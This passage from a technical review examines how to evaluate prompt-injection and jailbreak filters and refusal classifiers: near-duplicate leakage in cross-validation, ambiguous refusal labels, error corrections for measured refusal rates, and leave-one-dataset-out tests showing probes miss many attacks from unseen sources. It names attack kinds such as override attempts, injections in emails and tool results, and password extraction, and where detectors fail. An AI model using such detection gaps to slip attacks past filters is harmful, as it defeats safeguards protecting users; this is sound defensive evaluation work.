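4. Link two prompts if they agree on all five numbers in at least one band.

Two prompts agree on a given band with probability s^r, so the chance of linking them is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a link with 20 bands of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
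| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

These settings find nearly every pair with a similarity of 0.8, but they also link almost half the pairs at 0.5. The team should treat a link as a candidate and calculate the actual similarity before accepting it. In a large collection, even rare false links add up. If every pair of unrelated prompts in a collection of 12,111 had a similarity of 0.1, MinHash would link about 15,000 of those pairs by chance.

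A similarity cut-off of 0.8 finds some kinds of sibling far more reliably than others. Two different requests in the same template reach it only if the template is roughly eight times as long as the request. Prompts that share a page-long role-play template reach it easily, but the two prompts about locks and safes do not. Pasting one 60-character request into two unrelated 1,000-character templates produces two prompts with a similarity of about 0.03. Text overlap won't find such siblings, so the team needs to record which request each prompt came from.

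Grouping also misses paraphrases. "Ways to open a lock without its key" has a similarity of only 0.07 to "how to pick a lock". Translated prompts share almost no shingles with the original, and the same is true of prompts in an encoding such as Base64, which replaces the text with a different string of letters and digits. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their MinHash grouping fails on heavy paraphrasing, language switching and encoding, and they plan to add embeddings.

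Embeddings can catch paraphrases and, if the embedding model handles several languages, some translations. Encoded prompts need decoding first. The team has to choose a similarity cut-off. Narendra treats 0.85 as a strong paraphrase match and 0.70 as a looser overlap in topic. A cut-off low enough to catch distant paraphrases will also group prompts that merely discuss the same subject.

### Building folds from groups

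After linking prompts, the team merges them into prompt groups. If A links to B and B links to C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common. The team then assigns each whole group to a fold, trying to keep the share of harmful prompts similar across folds, and cross-fits as before.

A team also has to keep groups whole in the inner split between training and tuning prompts. Otherwise the threshold ends up too low, as it does when a team sets it on the training prompts themselves. Scoring the filter on separate groups would reveal the extra false alarms, but the team would still ship a threshold that is too low.

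Records from dataset construction identify near-duplicates more reliably than text matching does. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, used such records to split their benchmark, which tests whether AI tutors keep correcting a student who pushes back. The benchmark has no safety filter, but the structure of its data is typical. Each of 360 misconceptions produces nine dialogues, one for every combination of three levels of student confidence and three kinds of pressure. They assigned 108 misconceptions to development and 252 to testing, keeping all nine dialogues for each misconception on the same side. If they had divided the 3,240 dialogues at random in the same proportions, about 94 percent of the test dialogues would have shared a misconception with at least one development dialogue.

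Merging chains of links can group unrelated prompts. At a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, two prompts of equal length share about 89 percent of their shingles, so each link can replace the other 11 percent. The first and last prompts in a chain of ten can therefore share nothing. Boilerplate, such as an email header or a standard system prompt, can also link thousands of short prompts. One huge group then fills a fold or more, which makes the folds very uneven. Removing boilerplate before matching helps, as does splitting large groups until all the members of each group resemble each other.

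Grouping is harder when a dataset combines every template with every request. If a team puts the same 50 requests into each of ten templates and links prompts that share a template or a request, all 500 prompts end up in one group and no split is possible. The team has to choose between grouping by template, which tests the filter on new templates with familiar requests, and grouping by request, which tests it on new requests in familiar templates.

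To measure both at once, the team can hold out two templates and ten requests. It trains on the 320 prompts that contain none of them, scores the 20 that pair a held-out template with a held-out request, and leaves out the other 160. Scoring all 500 prompts this way takes 25 rounds.

Grouping also shows how little independent evidence a dataset may contain. If the filter catches every prompt from all ten templates when each is held out, it has passed ten tests on new templates. Even if the ten are a random sample of the templates attackers use, the binomial bound shows only that the miss rate on new templates is below 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Adding more requests to the same ten templates doesn't lower that limit.

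Near-duplicates also affect averages and confidence intervals. Tehabsim and colleagues test twelve families on Llama-2, and SAA contributes 500 of the 3,272 prompts, so one request would account for 15 percent of a TPR pooled over prompts. They avoid this by reporting each family separately and averaging over families. For a confidence interval, a team can repeatedly resample whole groups and recalculate the score. Goehausen and Sousa resample individual prompts within each combination of dataset and label, so their intervals will be too narrow if the datasets contain many near-duplicates.

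### Gate AI's missing comparison

Goehausen and Sousa cross-validate Gate twice, once with folds that split the data by row and once with folds that keep groups whole. The groups link both chunks of the same long prompt and prompts that MinHash identifies as having a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more, based on five-character shingles. The model, features and tuning method are the same in both runs. They call the row-wise F1 minus the grouped F1 the "leakage premium", meaning the part of the score that comes from near-duplicates in the filter's training data.

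An earlier version of the paper used grouped folds that didn't balance the share of attacks. F1 depends on how common attacks are, so some of the difference in F1 could have come from differences in that share between folds. The current version balances the share of attacks in both runs, which makes the comparison much more informative.

However, the paper does not report the value of the difference, or the number and size of the groups MinHash found. The headline figures all come from the row-wise folds. Every prompt in this evaluation fits in a single chunk, so the first kind of link joins nothing, and the comparison depends entirely on MinHash. Goehausen and Sousa note that without chunks or near-duplicate clusters, the grouped folds are equivalent to random ones and the difference is uninformative.

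A small difference could therefore mean that the datasets contain few near-duplicates, or that they contain many that MinHash misses. The second explanation is plausible for gandalf-ignore, a set of 777 attacks of which Gate catches 99.5 percent. As the name suggests, these attacks try to make a model ignore its instructions, so many could be paraphrases with little text in common. Very small differences would also be hard to tell from chance, since F1 already varies by 0.2 points among the five row-wise folds.

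Two of the paper's other checks can't reliably detect leakage from near-duplicates. One trains a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts, and an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, counts as a sign of a good split. Near-duplicates spread evenly over the folds make the two sets more alike, so a leaky split would pass. The other compares Gate's F1 on its training prompts with its F1 on the scored fold, and a large gap counts as a sign of overfitting. Near-duplicates raise the score on the scored fold and shrink that gap, so leakage could make this result look better too.

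Goehausen and Sousa have already done the grouped run, so they could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its F1, TPR and FPR alongside the row-wise results. The number of groups, the size of the largest and the share of prompts grouped with at least one other would show whether there were enough near-duplicates for grouping to make a detectable difference. A second run that groups prompts by their embeddings would test for paraphrases that MinHash misses.

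## How are classifiers that detect refusals in model replies tested?

Refusal classifiers measure how often a model refuses. Keeping near-duplicate prompts together is not enough to separate the replies used for tuning from those used for scoring. Different models' replies to the same prompt resemble each other, and so do one model's refusals across prompts, because each model tends to reuse its own stock phrases.

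### Phrase lists, trained classifiers and judges

The simplest refusal classifier searches a reply for phrases such as "I cannot". This suited early chatbots, which refused in very uniform language. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained classifiers on hand-labelled ChatGPT replies. Logistic regression, which adds up weights for words and short phrases, reached 90.6 percent accuracy. Its strongest signs of a refusal included "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model". BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, reached 96.5 percent.

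Phrase lists fail when a model declines in words that aren't on the list, or apologises and then helps. Rao and colleagues compared several methods on replies to prompts from XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. A keyword list had an F1 of 71.0 percent. A classifier trained to detect refusals on a different benchmark did slightly better, at 74.3. WildGuard reached 92.8, and GPT-4 with a judge prompt reached 98.1. A classifier trained to detect refusals on one benchmark may therefore not detect them well on another.

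### What counts as a refusal

For WildGuard's test set, Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs. The annotators' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful replies. Rao and colleagues used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then labelled the set with GPT-4 and rechecked the items where its label differed from the majority label. This catches slips, but it misses any mistake that GPT-4 and the annotators both made, and every label it changes moves towards GPT-4's.

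The replies that are hardest to classify neither help fully nor plainly decline. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Their annotators disagreed on all three, and WildGuard labelled them as refusals. Asked where to take a friend for dinner, a model asks what food the friend likes. Asked how to annihilate bed bugs, it says it can't give specific pest-control advice, then offers general information. Asked why black olives are weaker than men, it calls the question offensive and explains that food has no strength or weakness.

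Researchers classify such replies differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply without substance as a refusal but a purely clarifying question as ambiguous, so the dinner reply would probably be neither a refusal nor an answer. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) distinguishes between helping, deflecting and hard refusal. Two papers can therefore report different refusal rates for identical replies.

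Testers also have to choose how to turn annotators' votes into a label. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) labels a reply a refusal when the share of annotators who call it one reaches a set cut-off. If one annotator in three calls the bed-bug reply a refusal, it is labelled a refusal at a cut-off of one third but not at one half.

High overall agreement can hide disagreement on harder replies when most replies are easy. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on 95.8 percent of replies, but 86 percent of the sample were refusals. Agreement on partial refusals was only 48.6 percent.

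### What an agreement figure measures

Most recent papers test their classifier on a few hundred human labels or fewer. The table includes three more of these tests, from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026).

| Source | Classifier | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuard | 450 replies, three annotators | 96.3% where annotators agreed, 89.5% overall |
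| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Majority of three judges | 50 replies from five models, three annotators | 90.0% |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* | Two judges | 100 replies, mostly hard cases, one annotator | 91.0% where the judges agreed |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | One judge | 100 replies, two annotators | 95.0% |
| *Blind Refusal* | One judge, three categories | 200 replies, two annotators | Kappa 0.89 and 0.93 |
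| Garg and colleagues | One judge | 320 replies in each of five Indian languages, one reviewer per language | Kappa 0.85 to 0.91, but 0.56 in Telugu |

These figures can't be used to rank the classifiers because the samples differ so much. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 77 of the 100 replies were non-compliant, so a classifier that labeled every reply non-compliant would be right 77 percent of the time.

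Leaving out disputed replies raises the score. Joad and colleagues' annotators agreed on 401 of the 450 replies, and WildGuard matched them on about 386 of those, or about 96 percent. Across all 450, it matched the majority 89.5 percent of the time, so it was right on only about 17 of the 49 disputed replies. The 89.5 percent figure is the relevant one for a measured refusal rate, because that rate includes disputed replies too.

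The *Door-in-the-Face* paper deliberately sampled replies that judges were likely to get wrong, which lowers agreement, but its 91.0 percent figure leaves out 11 replies on which the two judges disagreed. Agreement over all 100 replies would be between 81 and 92 percent, depending on how a tie-breaker settled those 11. The paper's annotator saw neither the model's name nor the judges' verdicts. In Garg and colleagues' check, reviewers marked the judge's label as correct or incorrect, and seeing the label may have made them more likely to accept it.

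The errors are also mostly false refusals, in which a classifier labels a compliant reply as a refusal. This makes models look more cautious than they are. In *Door-in-the-Face*, seven of the eight disagreements were replies that the judges called declined and the annotator called compliant. All five errors in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* were false refusals, and its annotators were split on every one.

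### Holding out prompts, models or both

Labelled replies form a grid of prompts by models. AIMS's *XSTest*, a dataset page from a Stanford lab, lists 2,250 judgments, for 450 prompts answered by five model configurations. If a team randomly splits these judgments into five folds, a classifier scored on one reply has trained, on average, on about three other replies to the same prompt and 359 from the same configuration.

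Both kinds of overlap offer a shortcut. Suppose that on every prompt, nine models in ten behave alike. A classifier that sees the prompt can learn which prompts models usually refuse and score about 90 percent without using the reply. What it learned would not help it on a new prompt. Rao and colleagues block this shortcut by training on one refusal and one compliant reply for each prompt.

The other shortcut a classifier can take is to rely on a model's habitual wording. Rao and colleagues generated the paired replies with a fixed list of eight models and produced the test pairs by the same process. Their test set therefore mostly measures performance on new prompts answered by models whose replies were also in the training data.

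*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) trained a BERT classifier on replies from one model, Qwen, and applied it to all the models in the study. The classifier labelled 29.5 percent of Qwen's replies as refusals, compared with 24.5 percent for a rule-based method. Human annotators reviewed 100 replies on which the two methods disagreed and judged 98 to be refusals, which supports the classifier. But all 100 replies came from Qwen, so this check could miss errors on other models' replies. The paper acknowledges that other models' phrasing may affect how many refusals the classifier catches.

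What a team should hold out depends on how it will use the classifier.

| Held out | Use that a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random rows | Labelling more replies from the same models to the same prompts |
| Whole prompts | Testing the same models on new prompts |
| Whole models | Adding a new model to a fixed benchmark |
| Both | Testing new models on new prompts |

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe instructions, reports that its best fine-tuned judges score above 80 percent on agreement with human annotators, compared with 37.4 percent for keyword matching. These figures appear to be corrected for chance, because the paper describes another tool's 1.1 percent as nearly random guessing. The paper notes that the fine-tuned judges were trained on labelled replies to every instruction in the benchmark. This overlap is acceptable if researchers use the judges only to grade new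 models on those instructions, but the test replies should then come from models that were absent from training.

A refusal classifier needs to be tested again when it is used on different prompts. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used a SORRY-Bench judge to detect refusals by 32 models asked to design toxins, and validated the judge separately for that purpose.

Prompts and configurations can be held out together, just as templates and requests can. In each round on the AIMS grid, a team could set aside 90 prompts and one configuration, train on the 1,440 replies that involve neither, and score only the 90 replies that involve both. Five configurations still provide at most five tests on an unfamiliar model. The models come from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, so at least two configurations share a developer and may share phrasing. The other version of AIMS's *XSTest* covers 81 models, which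 would allow a much stronger test, but labelling that many replies by hand would be expensive.

Prompted judges should also be tuned and tested on different replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* calibrated its judge on 100 pilot replies before labelling thousands more, so agreement measured on the pilot replies would be biased.

Replies to one prompt can also distort an agreement figure even when no training is involved. In Garg and colleagues' Telugu sample, four prompts account for 46 of the 68 disagreements between the judge and the reviewer. Each prompt has at most 20 Telugu replies, from four models under five conditions. Without those four prompts, the disagreement rate would fall from 21 percent to 8 or 9 percent. A confidence interval for that rate should therefore be computed by resampling whole prompts, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* does for its refusal rates.

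### How classifier errors change a refusal rate

A classifier can mislabel other replies as refusals and miss real refusals, so a model's measured refusal rate on harmless prompts may be wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, estimates the true rate from the measured rate and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of refusals that the classifier labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other replies that it does not label as refusals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language-model judges.

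The observed rate consists of recognised refusals and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 labels 12 percent of replies as refusals, the corrected refusal rate is (0.12 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03), or 9.8 percent. In 1,000 replies, the classifier would have found 93 of 98 refusals and wrongly labeled 27 other replies as refusals.

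If the team had estimated sensitivity and specificity on replies that helped to train or tune the classifier, it might have got 0.97 and 0.99. The corrected rate would then be 11.5 percent, and the model would look more overcautious than it is. The next table separates the effects of the two errors and includes an observed rate of 90 percent, which a model might have on harmful prompts.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 12% observed | True rate if 90% observed |
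|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 9.8% | 94.6% |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 9.6% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 11.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 11.5% | 92.7% |

When refusals are rare, nearly all the error in the measured refusal rate comes from overestimating the classifier's specificity, because most replies are non-refusals that it could mislabel. If specificity were only 0.88, the classifier would report a refusal rate of 12 percent even for a model that never refused. A team measuring overcaution therefore needs many human-labelled non-refusals to estimate specificity well. Sensitivity matters more when refusals are common.

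The correction formula can also give a wrong result if specificity is calculated directly from a sample chosen by the judges' verdicts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* selected 25 replies that its judges had called refusals and 25 that they had not. Annotators agreed with the judges on 20 of the first group and all of the second. Calculating specificity directly from these counts gives 25/30, or 83 percent, and an observed refusal rate of 12 percent would then be corrected to −5.6 percent. The sample can instead be used to estimate the share of replies the judges call refusals that really are refusals, which is 80 percent. If the sample were representative of the replies being measured, the true rate would be 0.12 × 0.8, or 9.6 percent.

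*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same sensitivity and specificity for several models can bias comparisons between them, especially when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. Suppose two models each refuse 10 percent of harmless prompts. The classifier recognises 99 percent of one model's blunt refusals but only 75 percent of the other's soft deflections, with a specificity of 0.97 for both. It reports refusal rates of 12.6 and 10.2 percent. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.95 gives 10.4 and 7.8 percent, a difference that comes entirely from how the models phrase their refusals. Estimating the error rates from separate labels for each model would remove it.

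Uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity also makes the corrected rate uncertain. Near the values in this example, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about one point. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution assuming that the labelled calibration replies are independent of the replies whose rate the team wants to estimate. Reusing labels from training would break that assumption.

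### Cross-prediction

A team may want to train a refusal classifier and estimate a refusal rate from the same small set of human labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) combines cross-fitting with a correction for the classifier's errors. The method has five steps when applied to refusals.

1. Collect many unlabelled replies, and have people label a smaller random sample of the same kind. Divide the labelled replies into, say, ten folds.
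2. Train ten classifiers, each on all the labelled folds but one.
3. Run all ten on the unlabelled replies and average their predictions, which gives a provisional refusal rate.
4. Apply each classifier to the labelled fold it did not train on. Average the difference between prediction and human label over all the folds.
5. Subtract that difference from the provisional rate.

The estimate is unbiased even if the classifiers are poor. Each classifier was trained without the labelled replies it judges in step 4, just as it was trained without the unlabelled replies in step 3, so its errors are the same size on average in both steps. The correction uses only the net error, so it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

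For example, with 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled replies, the provisional rate might be 12.0 percent. If the classifiers wrongly flag 27 of the labelled replies as refusals and miss 5 real ones, the net excess is 22, or 2.2 points, so the corrected estimate is 9.8 percent. Zrnic and Candès' formula gives a 95 percent interval of about ±1.2 points if the ten classifiers make nearly the same predictions. The human labels alone would give an interval of ±1.8 points, and matching the narrower interval would take about 2,400 labels.

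A single split that used 500 replies for training and the other 500 to correct the bias would give an interval of about ±1.6 points, even if the classifier were just as accurate. When Zrnic and Candès used satellite images and a few hundred field labels to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015, cross-prediction also gave narrower intervals than either a single split or the field labels alone.

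The interval requires more assumptions than the estimate. The classifiers must be stable, meaning their predictions converge as the training data grow. Zrnic and Candès say this is hard to verify for complex models, although their intervals had the right coverage in experiments. The labelled and unlabelled replies must also be independent draws from one source, so a sample of cases chosen for their difficulty, like the one in *Door-in-the-Face*, would give the wrong correction. When several models answer each prompt, the team should sample whole prompts, keep all replies to a prompt in one fold, and calculate the interval from prompts rather than replies.

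With a finished classifier such as WildGuard, the team can skip the folds and use every label for the correction, provided the classifier was not trained or tuned on any of the labeled replies. Cross-prediction is useful when the team has to train its own classifier.

### When the labels share the judge's error

All these methods treat the labels as correct. An audit by Tehabsim and colleagues shows that this can be risky when the labels come from another model. They examined 40 replies that HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful compliance, had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The sample is small, but even the upper end of the 95 percent interval for that share (2 to 20 percent) is low.

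The other 37 may not be errors by HarmBench's own definition, because the audit used a stricter standard. The audit covered only replies marked harmful, so it can't show how many harmful replies HarmBench missed. Tehabsim and colleagues concluded that such labels did not reliably indicate actionable harm. They left the judge-based results out of their main findings and described their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful replies prevented.

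A classifier trained on HarmBench's verdicts and cross-fitted correctly could agree closely with HarmBench on held-out replies while reproducing verdicts that a stricter reader would reject. The Rogan–Gladen correction and cross-prediction would not fix this, because they would adjust the measured rate towards HarmBench's rate.

Refusal labels can have the same weakness, though probably to a smaller degree. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter WildGuard's training replies, then compared its labels with human votes on 500 items. GPT-4 matched the human votes on 95 percent of refusal labels but only 82 percent of labels for harmful replies. To find errors that a classifier and its labels share, a team needs people to label a random sample by a written rule, without seeing any model's output. The sample should include both replies the classifier labeled as refusals and replies it didn't.

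## Does a cross-fitted score hold for prompts from a new source?

Cross-fitting scores a filter on prompts from the same collections used to train and tune it, even when the team keeps each prompt group in a single fold. In use, the filter will receive prompts from people who contributed to none of those collections. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation imitates this: the team trains on all datasets but one, scores the filter on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Goehausen and Sousa include such a test among Gate's diagnostics, but Gate's headline figures come from folds in which all 16 datasets also supply training prompts.

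### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, compared the two approaches on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary material such as Enron emails. About 47 percent are attacks. His filter is a linear probe. It takes the activations that a language model produces at the end of the user's message, multiplies each by a fitted weight, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

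| Evaluation | Training prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | Other prompts from the same datasets | 0.996 |
| Official test splits of six datasets | Other prompts from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Only prompts from other datasets | 0.912 |

Under cross-validation, a benign prompt scores higher than a harmful one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs. This rises to about 88 when the prompts come from a new dataset.

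The score on the untouched prompts in the clean test set was slightly higher than the cross-validated score. It should have been lower if reusing prompts had inflated the cross-validated score, so prompt reuse doesn't explain the drop of 8.4 points. A team that used separate prompts for tuning and scoring would still have reported about 0.997. Near-duplicates within a dataset could have raised both the clean test score and the cross-validated score, since Fomin's duplicate audit looked for matches between datasets.

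The gap also appears with three other language models.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The four models have nearly the same cross-validation scores, and ranking them by those scores can give the wrong order. A team using them to choose between Llama and Qwen-3.5-4B would pick Qwen, which does 6.7 points worse on unseen datasets.

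For the six datasets with official test splits, Fomin also compares accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy when left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
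| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The results are hard to predict from the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, yet when the probe has not trained on them, it catches 90.8 percent of AdvBench and 42.8 percent of HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool results, the Llama probe catches 98.9 percent and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe catches none.

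### How solid is the 8.4-point gap?

The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 probes, one for each dataset left out (two closely related datasets count as one). Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, and judging by the dataset sizes, about 98 percent of the harmful-benign pairs compare scores from two different probes. As in cross-fitting, these scores aren't directly comparable, because one probe may give generally higher scores than another. This is much less of a problem in cross-validation, where the five probes train on nearly the same mix of data.

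Pooling may therefore account for part of the 8.4 points, but probably not most of it. When a dataset has both classes, one probe scores all its prompts, so its AUROC doesn't depend on comparing scores between probes. These leave-one-dataset-out AUROCs range from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA. The accuracies in the table above don't depend on such comparisons either, and four of the six fall by more than 16 points. Fomin also gives attacks and benign prompts equal total weight in training, which prevents the crudest shift, where removing a large set of attacks lowers every score.

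The choice of layer probably makes the gap look too small. For the comparison of four models, Fomin says he chose the layer and token position that the probe reads in each model by overall leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which means he tuned on the scoring set. On Llama, this accuracy varies from 71.6 to 82.3 percent over seven combinations, so the choice can matter a good deal. The Llama result itself seems unaffected, because it uses the final layer, at 81.8 percent, instead of the best one.

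The accuracy comparison by dataset has a different weakness, because its two columns use different prompts. Mosscap's official test split has 27,728 prompts, while the leave-one-dataset-out figure comes from a sample of 10,114. With samples this large, chance can't produce a 20-point gap, but the official split might be easier. Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so its 2.5-point gap could easily be noise.

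The published confidence interval for the 0.912, from 0.911 to 0.915, is far too narrow for predicting performance on a new source. It was calculated as if the prompts were independent draws, but the experiment contains only 17 new sources. Accuracy across these sources averages 80.6 percent, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Even if the 17 were a random sample of possible sources, the average would have a standard error of about 4 points, and accuracy on the next source could be anywhere from below 50 percent to nearly 100.

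### Does the probe recognise attacks or datasets?

Fomin proposes that probes learn to recognise where a prompt came from. In Mosscap, for example, every prompt is an attack and follows the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe that detects the system prompt can label all of Mosscap correctly without using anything the attacker wrote. This shortcut works on Mosscap's own test split but does not help when Mosscap is absent from training.

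Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. It was right 89.1 percent of the time when it used the raw activations that the main probe uses.

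Identifying a prompt's dataset would be most useful when all the prompts in that dataset have the same label, but the gap also appears in mixed datasets. Half of jayavibhav's prompts are attacks, and it has the largest gap in the table. Fomin reports an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points for five mixed datasets. With BIPIA, which is 95 percent attacks, he reports an average of 41.1 points, but this can't be right for the main probe. The probe's accuracy on BIPIA when that dataset is held out is 63.1 percent, so the gap there is at most 36.9 points and the average is at most about 21.

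To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin measured how much of its weight each feature keeps when each dataset is left out in turn. He counts a feature as a shortcut if its lowest retention is below 0.5. For example, a feature with a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.4 without jayavibhav has a lowest retention of at most 0.2. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama are shortcuts, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The Llama share rises from 14 percent with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56 percent with a cut-off of 0.7. Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a genuine sign of that attack will also lose its weight when the dataset is removed.

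Removing the 14 Llama features lowered the average AUROC over the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven ways to make the classifiers generalise better, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall leave-one-dataset-out result |
|---|---|
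| Penalise internal features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 points |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 points |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

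None of the remedies comes close to closing the gap. The largest gain is 0.7 points, and some of that may be luck because it is the best of seven attempts judged on the same datasets. Fomin says he did not tune the remedies exhaustively.

The most informative attempt was removing the directions that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injected emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the probe does use something in the targeted ones. They seem to mislead the probe on LLMail and help it find attacks on InjecAgent. If so, no single correction will work for both.

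The datasets may also define an attack differently. AdvBench counts a plain request for dangerous help as an attack, while collections of injected instructions may label a prompt malicious because it tries to override earlier instructions, even for a harmless purpose. A probe's training data doesn't show which definition a held-out dataset follows, and removing the probe's shortcuts would not fix that. Relabelling a sample from every dataset under one written policy would show how much of the gap comes from these different definitions.

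### What happens to the threshold?

The best threshold also varies by dataset. Fomin found that the threshold with the highest F1 on each left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. On the pooled predictions, a threshold of 0.01 gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5.

Part of this spread comes from F1 itself. Because 95 percent of BIPIA's prompts are attacks, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.98 on it, so a threshold near zero will score well. This doesn't explain the result on deepset, where flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.54. The probe seems to give low scores to the attacks in that dataset.

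At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe flags 0.4 percent of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, but 17.4 percent of the Enron emails. A team that measured false alarms only on prompts like Dolly's would badly underestimate how many emails the probe flags.

An AUROC of 0.912 is also a poor guide to how the probe performs when few false alarms are allowed. The next table shows the TPR at three false-positive rates, which are measured on the purely benign datasets, with each one left out of training in turn.

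| Attack type | TPR at 0.4% FPR | TPR at 3.0% FPR | TPR at 4.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 45.8% | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 20.4% | 55.6% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 20.5% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Injections in tool results | 24.3% | 87.9% | 94.5% |
| Password extraction | 11.5% | 54.1% | 63.4% |

At 0.4 percent, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 catches 48.5 percent of the jailbreaks, more than twice as many as the probe, and 37.3 percent of the indirect injections, nearly twice as many. At 3.0 percent, the rate of Meta's LlamaGuard filter, the probe catches more than twice as many indirect injections as LlamaGuard. Which type of filter looks better on new sources therefore depends on the budget.

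The comparison isn't quite even, because Fomin can leave a dataset out of his own probe's training but not out of a finished product's. Buyers have the same difficulty, so the best they can do is check whether the test prompts appear in the product's training data, if the developer discloses it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures this overlap directly for detectors of injected instructions.

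### Holding out whole kinds of attack

Leaving out one dataset may leave a closely related one in the training data. Fomin therefore ran a stricter test, leave-one-category-out, which removes every dataset in a category at once.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
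| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AUROC fell by another 2.8 points overall. The large drop for harmful requests shows that when Fomin left out only AdvBench or only HarmBench, the probe could still learn from the other, because their prompts have similar activations. The one-point differences mean little, because the published figures don't agree closely enough. Weighting the three indirect-injection datasets by size gives an accuracy of about 68 percent with one left out, not 62.3 percent.

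Adding training attacks of the same general type can also lower accuracy on a new source. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two indirect-injection datasets were left out of training along with it.

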